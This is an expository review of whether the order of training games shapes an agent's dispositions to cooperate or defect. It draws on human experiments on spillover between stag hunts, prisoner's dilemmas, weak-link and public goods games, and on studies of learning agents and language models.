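# How the Order of Training Environments Shapes an Agent's Strategic Dispositions

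## What are strategic dispositions, and how could training order shape them?

A strategic disposition is a stable tendency to cooperate, defect, trust or punish across different games and partners. A game here is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Experiments with people have found that playing one game can change how they play a later one, an effect economists call spillover or transfer. AI systems that learn by interacting with others may show it too. Developers choose the order of such a system's training environments, so they may unintentionally shape part of its disposition.

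Suppose two identical copies of a learning agent train on the same two games in opposite orders. The first copy plays a thousand rounds of a game in which trust pays off, then a thousand rounds of a game in which exploiting the partner does. The second copy plays the exploitation game first. Both then meet a stranger in a third game that is new to them. If the first copy cooperates with the stranger and the second defects, the difference must come from the order of training or from chance, because both copies played the same games for the same number of rounds.

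### The basic games

In *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, Duffy and Fehr (2017) built two of the standard games from a single payoff table by changing one number. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 20 each if both cooperate and 10 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets a "temptation" payoff. The game is a stag hunt when the temptation payoff is 15 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is 25. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

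Stag hunt:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 20, 20 | 0, 15 |
| Defect (play safe) | 15, 0 | 10, 10 |

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 20, 20 | 0, 25 |
| Defect | 25, 0 | 10, 10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 25 instead of 20 against a cooperator, and 10 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect they get 10 each, when they could have had 20 each by cooperating. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or catch a rabbit alone. Each does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, and by defecting to catch a rabbit if not. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the difference between the games in terms of greed and fear.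 Both motives favour defection in the prisoner's dilemma, since a defector profits from a cooperator and also avoids being exploited, but only fear favours it in the stag hunt.

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. Leaving aside strategies that randomise, the stag hunt has two, one where both players cooperate and one where both play safe. Mutual cooperation is payoff dominant, meaning that it leaves every player at least as well off as the other equilibrium does. But playing safe is risk dominant, because a player who thinks the other equally likely to do either expects 12.5 from playing safe and 10 from cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if a player thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

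The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium to expect, so a player with little else to go on may rely on what happened last time. A shared history of play that leads players to expect the same again is called a precedent.

Larger groups face the same problem in the weak-link game, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone chooses, as when the slowest worker sets the pace of a production line. Suppose each worker picks an effort from 1 to 7, loses one point per unit of their own effort, and receives two points per unit of the lowest effort in the group. If all choose 7, each nets 7 points, and if all choose 1, each nets 1. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. But if one worker drops from 7 to 1 while the others stay at 7, the others each end up with −5 points, so even a little doubt about one colleague is enough reason to choose a lower effort.

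The public goods game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma for groups, because each contribution benefits everyone but returns less to the contributor than he put in. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*, gave each of four players 20 points to keep or put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so each point returned half a point to its giver. If all four players contribute everything, each finishes with 40 points, and if nobody contributes, each finishes with 20. If one player keeps all his points while the other three contribute everything, he finishes with 50 and the others with 30 each.

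### Why repetition makes expectations matter

Repetition makes the prisoner's dilemma somewhat like a stag hunt. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance, δ, that the same two players meet again. A player can now make cooperation conditional, for example by playing Grim, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects once and then always defects. At the payoffs above, someone who defects against Grim gains 5 points immediately (25 instead of 20) and loses 10 points in every later round (10 instead of 20). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Defecting therefore raises a player's expected total only if 5 is more than 10δ/(1 − δ), which means δ is below one third.

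Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) give the general condition in their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Let g be the gain from defecting on a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector, each as a fraction of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Here g is 0.5 and ℓ is 1. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ is at least g/(1 + g), which is again one third. For cooperation to be worthwhile to a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow Grim or always defect, δ must reach (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), or 0.6. Above that level, cooperation is risk dominant.

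Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however high δ is, so players still have to work out which equilibrium they are in. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 human subjects from 15 papers and looked at first-round choices in the seventh repeated game each subject played. When cooperation could be an equilibrium, 49% of subjects cooperated, compared with 14% when it could not. Even when cooperation was risk dominant, only 56% cooperated. People's choices in these games therefore depend substantially on something other than whether the payoffs favour cooperation, and expectations from earlier play are an obvious candidate.

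### What a disposition consists of

A single defection is weak evidence of a disposition, because any player who cares only about his own payoff has reason to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperativeness is a property of a learning agent's policy, the rule by which it turns observations into actions, rather than of a single action. No single action counts as defection in their apple-gathering game, so they measured how often an agent fired a beam that could temporarily remove its rival from play. Agents trained where apples were scarce fired more often. This shows that they adapted to that game. Before calling it a disposition, we would want to see the same agents behave more aggressively in other games and with other partners.

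Dispositions also vary in strength. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) scores cooperativeness from −3 to +3 by how much it takes to override an agent's leaning. Near zero, moderate incentives in the task can override it. At ±2 only very high stakes can, and at ±3 nothing can. Excess cooperation counts as a bias on this scale, just as refusal does. This seems right, because an agent that cooperates with a partner who is plainly exploiting it has not learned anything useful about trust.

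Agents may cooperate equally often for different reasons. One may expect others to cooperate (a belief), another may want to cooperate if others do (a preference), and a third may repeat what worked in the past without reconsidering whether it still works (a habit). Engl and colleagues measured the first two separately. They asked subjects to estimate what the rest of the group would contribute, and then to state what they would give at each possible average from 0 to 20. The second set of answers does not depend on expectations. A subject who would match any average gives 5 if he expects 5, and 15 if he comes to expect 15, with no change in his preferences. Peysakhovich and Rand's explanation of carry-over in *Habits of Virtue* involves habit. They propose that people internalise norms that usually succeed under everyday institutions, and then apply them where those institutions do not reach.

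The choice of game helps tell these apart. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does better by defecting whatever it believes its partner will do, so cooperation suggests a preference, a habit or a mistake. In the stag hunt above, beliefs alone can explain why one agent cooperates and another doesn't. An agent that thinks its partner is 60% likely to cooperate should play safe, and one that thinks its partner is 70% likely to cooperate should cooperate, though both want the same thing.

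Ability is a further complication with AI systems. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) separates how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have the means, such as knowing that a partner is similar enough to reason as they do. Training could instil a preference for helping other agents, or it could merely teach an agent how to signal. In the second case, the agent might cooperate more in its next game without wanting to help its partner any more than before.

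### Order, mix and plain learning

An agent that defects at the end of its training may simply have learned the game it was playing then. When Engl and colleagues' subjects played two public goods games side by side with no enforcement, average contributions to one of them fell from 11.45 points in the first period to 4.33 in the twentieth. The rules never changed, and the decline can be explained without carry-over.

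One agent may end up warier than another because its training included a harsh game that the other's did not. This is a mix effect, meaning a difference in final behaviour that comes from which environments the agents trained in, whatever their order. An order effect is a difference in final behaviour between agents that trained in the same environments in different orders.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, makes this distinction for historical processes in general. He calls a process path dependent if the order of past events matters, and "phat" dependent if only the events themselves matter. Scholars often confuse the two. Their standard example of path dependence is an urn from which someone repeatedly draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour. The odds on the next draw depend on how many balls of each colour have been drawn but not on their order, so by Page's definition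 the urn is only phat dependent.

*When Order Affects Performance* (Bednar and Page, 2018) presents a model with a true order effect. A large population plays games in which each player either keeps to tradition or innovates. Two innovators get θ each, two traditionalists get 16 − θ each, and a mismatched pair gets 4 each. Three quarters of the players, a share called cultural sway (γ), begin a new game by repeating their play from the most similar earlier one. The rest begin with the action that would give the highest payoff if everyone chose it. All players then move to the action with the higher payoff.

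In the first game, θ = 7. Tradition pays each player 9 if everyone chooses it, and innovation pays 7, so the population settles on tradition. In the second game, θ = 9, and everyone would earn more if they all innovated. But three quarters of the players start with tradition, so tradition earns 6.25 on average and innovation 5.25, and the innovators switch to tradition. If the two games are played in reverse order, everyone innovates in both, by the same arithmetic. In a third game with θ = 8, where the two actions are equally good, the first population will keep to tradition and the second will innovate.

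### The crossed design

That third game makes the comparison fair. Without it, an experimenter who trains one group on A then B and another on B then A would end up comparing play in B with play in A, and any difference could come from the games themselves. Duffy and Fehr ran both orders. Some of their groups played the stag hunt, then the prisoner's dilemma, then the stag hunt again, while others began and ended with the prisoner's dilemma, so the final games differed. One can instead compare the stag hunt as a first game with the stag hunt as a second game, but this compares new players with players who have already played about thirty rounds. It tests whether earlier play matters, not whether the order of two earlier games does.

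A crossed design trains one group of agents on game A and then game B, and another on B and then A, with equal amounts of each game. Both groups then take the same test, C. Since only the order of training differs, a reliable difference in how they play C is an order effect. Adding groups that train on only A or only B before C reveals the mix effect, and a group that goes straight to C shows how agents play it without training on either game.

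Experimenters cannot copy a person, so they randomly assign people to different orders and compare the averages. They can copy a software agent and train each copy in a different order, which can make the comparison much more precise. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that researchers can generally observe and control an AI agent's internal states and surroundings, which makes it easier to isolate causes. Training still involves chance, though, so a difference between just two copies is weak evidence that order matters.

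Comparing copies trained in opposite orders has two limits. First, copies that play the same games may still have different experiences. A copy that has learned distrust in A may provoke defection in B from partners who would otherwise have cooperated. Scripted partners follow the same rules throughout, but if partners learn, their own adaptation becomes part of the order effect. Second, the two groups finish on different games, so a test given right after training cannot distinguish a lasting disposition from a temporary effect of the last game.

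### Where an AI system keeps its history

An AI system can store a history in its weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), in its prompt or in an external memory. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts by trial and error and adjusts its policy to earn more reward over time. Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training, usually on a narrower set of examples or tasks. A curriculum is the sequence of environments an agent trains in.

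Some features of reinforcement learning could make a curriculum's order matter, by giving either earlier or later games more influence. Leibo and colleagues' agents chose all their actions at random at first, but only one in ten by the end. An agent that changed games halfway through such a schedule would explore the second game less than the first. If it had already stopped trying cooperation, it would gather no evidence about what cooperation would earn in the new game, so the earlier game would have more influence. But the same agents learned from a store of experience that discarded old data to make room for new, which would give the later game more influence. The experiments studied each game separately, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

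A language model can adapt to a record of past games in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) used this method. After each game in a sequence, another model wrote strategic lessons from the logs, and the experimenters put these lessons at the start of later prompts. One condition used a planned order of games, and another used the same games in a random order. An agent can also have external memory, a file or database outside the model that it can write to in one session and read in another. The contents affect behaviour only when they are put back into the prompt, but they can outlast any single conversation.

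Deleting a prompt or memory file removes any order effect that comes from the history in it, whereas an order effect in the weights stays with the model through every new conversation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperative dispositions differ between providers and between model generations, and attributed these differences to training choices not intended to produce them. Those models differ in much besides the order of their training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of order.

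One way to separate the effects of a model's weights from those of its prompt is to hold one fixed and vary the other. *Coopshift* (2026) compares models at three successive stages of training (base, fine-tuned and aligned) and measures how much a longer history of play changes cooperation at each stage. It also gives the fine-tuned and aligned versions identical records of past play, so differences in their responses come from their weights.

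## Does playing one game change how people play the next?

Experiments with people have produced very different results. Peysakhovich and Rand found that people gave more than twice as much to a stranger after twenty minutes of games that rewarded cooperation as after twenty minutes of games that rewarded defection. Duffy and Fehr moved groups back and forth between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, and most groups played each game much as newcomers did. Both findings are probably sound. Most of the disagreement seems to arise because the later games differed in how much a player's history could affect play.

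### From repeated games to generosity

Peysakhovich and Rand ran their laboratory experiments at Harvard in 2012. Participants began with a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each. Mutual cooperation paid each player 4 units, mutual defection paid each player 1, and cooperating with a defector paid nothing. In one version, the long games, defecting against a cooperator paid 5 and the chance of another round with the same partner was 7/8, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. In the other, the short games, defecting against a cooperator paid 6 and the chance of another round was only 1/8, so most games ended after a single round.

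In the long games, cooperating was worthwhile with anyone who might reciprocate. If a player thought the partner was equally likely to always defect or to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, the player could expect to earn 19.5 units by playing tit-for-tat and 10 by always defecting. In the short games, defecting on a cooperator gained a player 2 units immediately and risked less than half a unit of later earnings, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. Participants learned to play the two kinds of game differently, and in the first experiment they cooperated in about 71% of their decisions in the long games and 15% in the short ones.

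The 96 people in that experiment then played four one-shot games with anonymous partners. One was a public goods game. In another, the dictator game, one player divides 100 units with a recipient who has no say. In the trust game, a trustor decides whether to hand 50 units to a trustee, the experimenters triple the money, and the trustee chooses how much to return. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of 100 units to a responder, who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Participants made decisions in every role and did not learn any results until the end.

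| Decision | After short games | After long games | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: share given | 9.5% | 22.7% | 13.2 |
| Public goods: share contributed | 26.2% | 39.5% | 13.3 |
| Trustee: share returned | 22.1% | 33.7% | 11.6 |
| Trustor: people who handed over the money | 46.2% | 54.6% | 8.4 |
| Ultimatum: share offered | 35.0% | 38.3% | 3.3 |

All the differences except the trustors' were statistically significant. The differences are mix effects, because each group played only one of the two environments.

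Cooperation earns players more units, so the long-game players might have given more simply because they had more. To prevent this, the experimenters started the short-game players with 150 units and the long-game players with 40. By the end of the repeated games, the short-game players had 231 units on average and the long-game players had 206, so the more generous group was slightly poorer. Mood does not seem to explain the result either, though the experimenters measured it only after the one-shot games.

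Trustors who came from the long games expected trustees to return 48 units on average, while those from the short games expected 33. Such expectations can't explain what dictators give, because a dictator's recipient makes no choice. But dictators might still give more if they think the recipient is probably kind, or if they feel grateful to the people in the room. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore ran another experiment online with 237 Americans, whose recipients had not played the earlier games and would receive nothing else. People who came from cooperative games gave 27.4% of their 80 cents, compared with 16.5% for those who came from uncooperative games.

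In the online version, every repeated game had the same 0.8 chance of another round. The experimenters created the two environments by matching each participant with either four partners who had chosen tit-for-tat in advance or four who had chosen to always defect. So partners' behavior can produce carry-over even when the expected length of the games is the same.

The online version also has many more independent observations, which is the best reason to believe the dictator result. In the laboratory, everyone in a session played the same version and influenced the others, and the first experiment had only three sessions of each kind. Six sessions can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways. Even if every long-game session had been more generous than every short-game session, chance alone would produce a split that clean, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Online, each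 participant faced partners whose strategies were already fixed, so the 237 results are independent.

A second laboratory experiment, with 122 people, measured punishment. Participants watched others play and could spend up to 20 units to reduce a player's earnings, with no benefit to themselves. People who had played the long games spent about 9 units punishing the most selfish behaviour, and people who had played the short games spent about 7. The long-game group also punished cooperators less.

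Across the experiments, 394 people rated their agreement with the statement that most people can be trusted, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.26 after cooperative games and 2.85 after uncooperative ones, so the carry-over extended to a question unrelated to the games. It seems unlikely that twenty minutes of play changed anyone's long-held view of people, and Peysakhovich and Rand do not suggest that it did.

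### The social heuristics hypothesis

Peysakhovich and Rand explain carry-over with the social heuristics hypothesis, which says that habits are automatic responses people can override if they stop to think. Someone who thinks through an anonymous one-shot game will notice that generosity brings no return there, so carry-over should be weaker in people who tend to reflect.

The experimenters tested this with three short problems that have tempting wrong answers. In one, Mark and Adam's ages add up to 28, and Mark is 20 years older. Many people answer that Adam is 8, but he is 4. Among the 65 participants who got at least one problem wrong, those who had played the long games transferred 16 percentage points more than those who had played the short games, averaged over the five decisions. Among the 31 who got everything right, the long-game players transferred 3 points less, a difference indistinguishable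 from zero. Punishment followed a similar pattern in the second experiment.

This fits the hypothesis, but 31 people over six sessions is a small sample, and reflectiveness was not randomly assigned. People who do well on such problems may just notice sooner that the payoffs have changed. They would then show less carry-over even if the others' carry-over came from a mistaken belief about the new game rather than an automatic response.

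### Institutions that punish free-riding

In the long games, people benefited from cooperating because partners could retaliate. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, in *From good institutions to good norms*, tested whether punishment by a central authority has the same after-effect. It could have had the opposite effect, because outside incentives can displace people's own motives. For example, when an Israeli daycare began to fine parents who collected their children late, more of them came late.

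In the experiment, 516 American participants played ten rounds of an online public goods game in groups of three. In some groups, each player had a fixed chance of between 5% and 20%, depending on the group, of being inspected by an authority, which fined inspected players 1.5 points for every point they had kept. Even at 20%, the expected fine was 0.3 points per point kept, less than the 0.5 or more that the player gained by keeping it. A purely selfish player would therefore have contributed nothing. Yet people in the groups with inspections contributed 83% of their points on average, compared with 46% in groups without them, and a 5% chance of inspection worked about as well as a 20% chance.

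All participants then played a dictator game and a punishment game with new partners. Those from groups with inspections gave 32.4% of their money in the dictator game, and the others gave 25.3%. In the punishment game, participants could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had taken money from a third person. Those from groups with inspections spent 28.4% of their money on this, and the others spent 25.6%, but this difference is not reliable.

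The order of these two tests mattered. When the punishment game came first, people from groups with inspections spent slightly less on punishment than the others did. When it came straight after the dictator game, they spent more than the others (about 32% against 20%). Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that people who have just kept most of the money for themselves may feel hypocritical about punishing selfishness. This could also explain why Peysakhovich and Rand found an effect on punishment, since their participants made their dictator decisions immediately before their punishment decisions. The evidence that a cooperative environment makes people enforce cooperation is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them generous.

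The two papers share an author, Rand, but interpret punishment differently. Peysakhovich and Rand took the extra punishment as a sign that their participants had adopted cooperation as a norm to follow and enforce. Stagnaro and colleagues argue that a new norm would have raised punishment directly. They think people carry over the particular behaviour that the earlier environment rewarded, and the inspections rewarded contributing, not punishing. Their overall comparison is too imprecise to settle this, because it is compatible with a rise in punishment larger than the rise in giving. The results from people who played the punishment game first are better evidence for their view.

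Other evidence for the social heuristics hypothesis is mixed. Stagnaro and colleagues cite an analysis of 51 studies in which prompting people to deliberate made them cooperate less, as the hypothesis predicts. But in another analysis, of 22 studies, prompting people to rely on intuition raised giving in the dictator game only among women. If carry-over works through intuition, it might also be stronger in women, but Stagnaro and colleagues found no such difference.

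Another research group, using different methods, also found that the effects of institutions carry over between games. Engl and colleagues had groups play two identical public goods games side by side, with enforcement in only one. Cooperation also rose in the game without enforcement, by as much as 30 to 40% of the direct effect of enforcement. Participants became more willing to match others' contributions and expected more cooperation, even from strangers.

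### Where history made little difference

Duffy and Fehr recruited 140 students at the University of Pittsburgh and divided them into 14 groups of ten. In each round, every player played a random, anonymous member of the same group. After each round, a participant rolled a die, and a six ended the sequence of rounds. The experimenters changed the temptation payoff after about 30 rounds in total and changed it back after about 30 more. Some groups switched between temptation payoffs of 15 and 25. The others switched between 10 and 30, which made their two games less alike.

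The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative in each stage, with the temptation payoffs in brackets.

| Order of games | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (30), stag hunt (10), prisoner's dilemma (30) | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| Stag hunt (10), prisoner's dilemma (30), stag hunt (10) | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (25), stag hunt (15), prisoner's dilemma (25) | 10% | 63% | 12% |
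| Stag hunt (15), prisoner's dilemma (25), stag hunt (15) | 68% | 5% | 67% |

People who met a game in stage 2 played it much like newcomers, who met it in stage 1. In the easier stag hunt, both groups cooperated 99% of the time. In the harder one, newcomers cooperated 68% of the time and people who had just played a prisoner's dilemma 63%. Thirty rounds of successful cooperation in a stag hunt didn't raise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma that followed, where people cooperated slightly less than newcomers did.

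The opening choices show no early rise in cooperation after the stag hunt, which an average over thirty rounds could have hidden. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 30, 60% of newcomers cooperated, compared with 40% of people who had just played the stag hunt. With a temptation payoff of 25, the figures were 43% and 28%. Perhaps people who had just seen the temptation payoff jump took it as a warning.

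Participants' expectations changed just as fast. In most sessions, Duffy and Fehr asked participants how many of the other nine would cooperate. When the temptation payoff rose from 10 to 30, the expected share was 39 percentage points lower than at the start of the session, before anyone had played a round of the new game. A participant's first choice of the session predicted whether they would cooperate when the prisoner's dilemma began, but cooperative experience in the stag hunt did not. People who had cooperated in that first choice were 15 to 28 points more likely to cooperate when the game changed, even after allowing for what they expected of others. This looks like a disposition they brought to the laboratory.

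Defection carried over in two of the 14 groups, both of which played the more similar pair of games. One group learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and kept defecting in the stag hunt. The other settled on playing safe in its first stag hunt, defected throughout the prisoner's dilemma, and mostly played safe when it played the stag hunt again. No group carried full cooperation from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

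### How much room the next game leaves

Carry-over from an earlier game has a good chance of appearing in a one-shot game with no feedback. In a dictator game, no one punishes or exploits a player who gives away a fifth of the money. In Duffy and Fehr's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a cooperator could lose money to a defector as early as the first round, and usually lost some soon afterwards.

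Cooperation was also unusually hard to sustain in their version of the game. Partners changed every round, so nobody could reward or punish a particular person. Cooperation could be an equilibrium only through the threat that one defection would spread until the whole group defected. Newcomers ended up cooperating about 10% of the time. In the easier stag hunt, newcomers cooperated 99% of the time, so a good history could add almost nothing, and the incentive to cooperate was strong enough to overcome a bad one. Of the four games, only the harder stag hunt left the outcome really open, and it was also the only one in which a group carried over defection learned in a prisoner's dilemma.

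Peysakhovich and Rand's results show a similar gradient within a single experiment. The effect was 12 to 13 points in the three decisions where a selfish person would transfer nothing. It was only 3 points for offers in the ultimatum game, where even a selfish proposer has reason to make a fair offer because the responder may reject a low one. The game people played earlier seems to matter less when self-interest already gives them a reason to be generous.

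Behavior does not always carry over to one-shot games, however. Peysakhovich and Rand cite an experiment by Bohnet and Huck, who found that people behaved much the same in a one-shot trust game whether they had previously played with changing partners or repeatedly with the same one.

Behavior can also carry over when the second game is repeated. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2018), people played one set of repeated games with a high chance of another round and one with a low chance. Whichever set came first, they typically cooperated when the chance was high and defected when it was low. But those who moved from the high chance to the low one cooperated more than usual for a while. As in Duffy and Fehr's experiment, current incentives outweighed earlier experience, though not immediately.

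Chang (2024), in *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reports a more lasting effect. Students at Indiana University played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a 75% chance of another round. Mutual cooperation paid each player 48 in the easy game and 32 in the hard one, and the other payoffs were the same. Under the conditions that Dal Bó and Fréchette give, cooperation can be an equilibrium in the hard game, but it is not risk dominant, because a player should cooperate only if more than 81% sure that the partner will reciprocate. In the easy game, the threshold is 16%. Students who began with the easy game cooperated more in the hard game than those who began with the hard one, and the difference persisted. Playing the hard game first did not reduce cooperation in the easy one.

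Chang gives no cooperation rates, and only two sessions of eight people played the games in each order, so this is suggestive at best. Still, one would expect carry-over here, because a player in the hard game who is confident enough in their partner has good reason to cooperate. Partners also stayed together throughout each repeated game, so two confident players could reward each other's trust. Duffy and Fehr's participants could not do this because they had a new partner every round.

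A more recent experiment found the same one-sided pattern. *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma* (Cheng and Zhao, 2025) compared games divided into rounds with games in continuous time, where players can change their action at any moment. Players gain little by defecting in continuous time because their partner can respond almost at once. People who had played in continuous time cooperated significantly more when they later played in rounds, but playing in rounds first did not reduce cooperation in continuous time.

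### Visible changes and the choice of comparison

Duffy and Fehr made the change of game very obvious. They told participants in advance that the payoffs might change, and displayed the stag hunt in red and the prisoner's dilemma in black. Participants may have felt that the experimenters wanted them to respond to the change. Duffy and Fehr acknowledge this, but point out that people who had just switched games played much like newcomers, who had seen no change. This is a fair reply, because a wish to please the experimenters would not obviously lead people to the same level of cooperation as newcomers.

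Obviousness cannot be the whole explanation, because Peysakhovich and Rand's participants also knew that they were starting new games. The kind of change may matter more. When a single number changes in a familiar table, players can easily see the difference and expect others to see it too. The similarities between a dictator game and a prisoner's dilemma are much less clear, so people may rely on a general sense of how to behave in that setting. In an earlier experiment by the economists Knez and Camerer, carry-over depended on how similar the descriptions of the two games were.

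The experiments also differed in what they compared. Peysakhovich and Rand compared people with a cooperative history to people with an uncooperative one, but had no group that went straight to the one-shot games, so they cannot tell whether the long games made people more generous or the short games made them less so. They predicted that Americans would behave like the long-game group without any training, because everyday life in the United States already rewards cooperation.

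If they are right, a cooperative stag hunt should have changed little for students in Pittsburgh, and only the groups that began with defection provided a real test. Chang's result counts against this, because the Indiana students became more cooperative after an easy game. An experiment comparing groups with a cooperative history, an uncooperative history and no history would settle the matter.

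### How much fourteen groups can show

Duffy and Fehr had 14 independent observations rather than 140, because the ten people in each group played together for ninety minutes and affected one another's choices. Only three or four groups played the games in each order. The small sample hardly matters for the prisoner's dilemmas and the easier stag hunt, because almost all the groups behaved alike in those games.

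Among groups that played the harder stag hunt first, cooperation ranged from 24% to 97%. With so much variation, comparing four groups with four others could detect only a very large effect, so the averages of 68% and 63% are weak evidence that a history of defection makes no difference. Players' expectations suggest that it may make some difference. Newcomers to this game expected 75% of the others to cooperate, while people who came from the prisoner's dilemma expected 58%, although the group that kept defecting accounts for part of the gap.

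Averages may also be a poor way to detect carry-over in a game with two equilibria. If every member of a group becomes a little more suspicious, the group may stay just above the two-thirds confidence that cooperation requires in this stag hunt, and cooperate as before. If a few early defections push confidence below that level, the whole group may end up choosing the safe option. A modest effect on individuals could therefore leave most groups unchanged but cause an occasional group to stop cooperating.

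## What carries over from one game to another?

Suppose two people play several rounds of a weak-link game together and both choose 7, the highest effort, every time. They then start a prisoner's dilemma, and both cooperate. They may just be repeating the number 7. They may have noticed that the two games have similar payoffs, or learned a general principle, such as choosing whatever is best for everyone. Each may trust this particular partner. Or the experience may have made them value cooperation more.

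These explanations predict different results when the actions are relabeled or the partner is replaced. New labels should stop a habit of choosing 7, and a new partner should stop behavior based on trust in the old one. A changed preference should persist in both cases. Carry-over that depends on a familiar label or partner isn't a strategic disposition.

### Labels and payoffs

*Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000) distinguishes two ways games can be alike. Games are descriptively similar if they share surface features, such as the number of players and the names of the actions. They have similar payoffs if they pose the same strategic problem, such as a choice between a risky equilibrium that is better for everyone and a safe one that is worse.

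Pairs of students played five rounds of a weak-link game and then five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. In both games, each player chose a number from 1 to 7. In the prisoner's dilemma, each step up cost the player 10 cents and gave the partner 20 cents. If both players chose 7, they got $2.10 each, and if both chose 1, they got $1.50 each. If one chose 1 and the other chose 7, the player who chose 1 got $2.70 and the other got 90 cents.

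Over five rounds, defecting throughout is an equilibrium. If players are unsure whether their partner is purely selfish, cooperating until near the end can be one too, because a reputation for cooperating is then valuable. Players therefore face much the same problem in the repeated game as in the weak-link game.

Other pairs moved from the weak-link game to a prisoner's dilemma with only three actions, the old actions 1, 4 and 7 renumbered 1, 2 and 3. The payoffs were as similar as before, but the action numbers no longer matched. Control pairs played one of the two prisoner's dilemmas twice. The table shows what players did in the opening round and what they guessed their partner would do.

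| | No earlier game | After the same prisoner's dilemma | After the weak-link game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven actions: chose the most cooperative | 15% | 30% | 71% |
| Seven actions: expected it of the partner | 35% | 50% | 83% |
| Three actions: chose the most cooperative | 29% | 42% | 50% |
| Three actions: expected it of the partner | 46% | 63% | 59% |

With seven actions, the weak-link game had a large and statistically significant effect on choices. With three, the effect was small and not significant.

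Players earned 10 cents for correctly guessing their partner's choice, and 83% expected the partner to repeat the number too. This suggests that they weren't acting only out of habit, since habit alone would give them no particular reason to expect the same of their partner. The weak-link game had apparently set a precedent, and the number 7 may have helped both players recognize which action would continue it.

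The evidence that labels matter is weaker than the evidence that the precedent does. The 71% and 50% are 17 of 24 players and 11 of 22, and chance could easily produce a gap that size. The control pairs for the three-action game were students at Caltech, while all the other players were at the University of Chicago, so a difference between the two student bodies could have hidden an effect. Camerer and Knez also didn't test games with matching labels but different payoffs, which would have shown whether labels are enough by themselves. They conclude that carry-over works best between games with similar descriptions, but add that they wouldn't bet heavily on it.

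Nearly all the pairs reached 7 in the weak-link game, so the experiment could not compare successful histories with unsuccessful ones. Camerer and Knez therefore turned to groups of three, which find coordination harder. Only one of the seven groups that began with three members reached 7. The experimenters built four more groups by letting a pair play first and then adding a newcomer, who saw a record of the pair's choices. All four played 7 in every round. The newcomers had no habit to repeat, so knowing what others have done seems to be enough to establish a precedent, at least within the same game.

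All the groups then played a three-person prisoner's dilemma. In the opening round, 11 of the 15 players from successful groups chose 7, compared with 4 of the 18 from unsuccessful groups. Their expectations differed even more: 12 of the 15 expected the others to choose 7, compared with 3 of the 18. But groups weren't randomly assigned to succeed or fail, so the earlier success may not have caused these differences. Trusting people may be more likely both to reach 7 in one game and to cooperate in the next. Also, four of the five successful groups were the ones that had started as pairs and played for longer.

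### General principles

The economist John Van Huyck bet David Cooper, also an economist, five dollars that a group that had learned to cooperate in stag hunts would go on to choose high numbers in an eight-person weak-link game. They ran the experiment with two groups. Both learned to cooperate in the stag hunts but soon dropped to the safe choice in the weak-link game.

Cooper won, but the test was very demanding. A player who thinks each of the others is 80% likely to cooperate has good odds in a two-person stag hunt. In the eight-person game, all seven others must choose high, and the chance of that is only 0.8^7, or about 21%. Most of the players could therefore carry a principle over without it showing in the result.

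*Coordination and Transfer* (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2017) describes a less demanding test. Groups of eight played 75 stag hunts in changing pairs. The payoffs changed from round to round, and the safe action moved at random between the first and second position, so remembering its label didn't help. The groups then played 14 games in which all eight members chose a number from 1 to 7. Before each game, the computer announced a rank, such as second-lowest or fifth-lowest. Players earned most by matching the number at that rank among the other seven choices, and everyone could earn more if that number was high. Each player got 260 points if all eight chose 7, but only 140 if all chose 1.

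The 12 groups that had played the stag hunts chose higher numbers than 14 groups that had not. The difference was largest for low ranks, where a few cautious players can lower the result for everyone. It disappeared for the highest rank, where players who had not played the stag hunts already chose high numbers. In this experiment too, carry-over was greater where the new game left more room for earlier play to affect choices.

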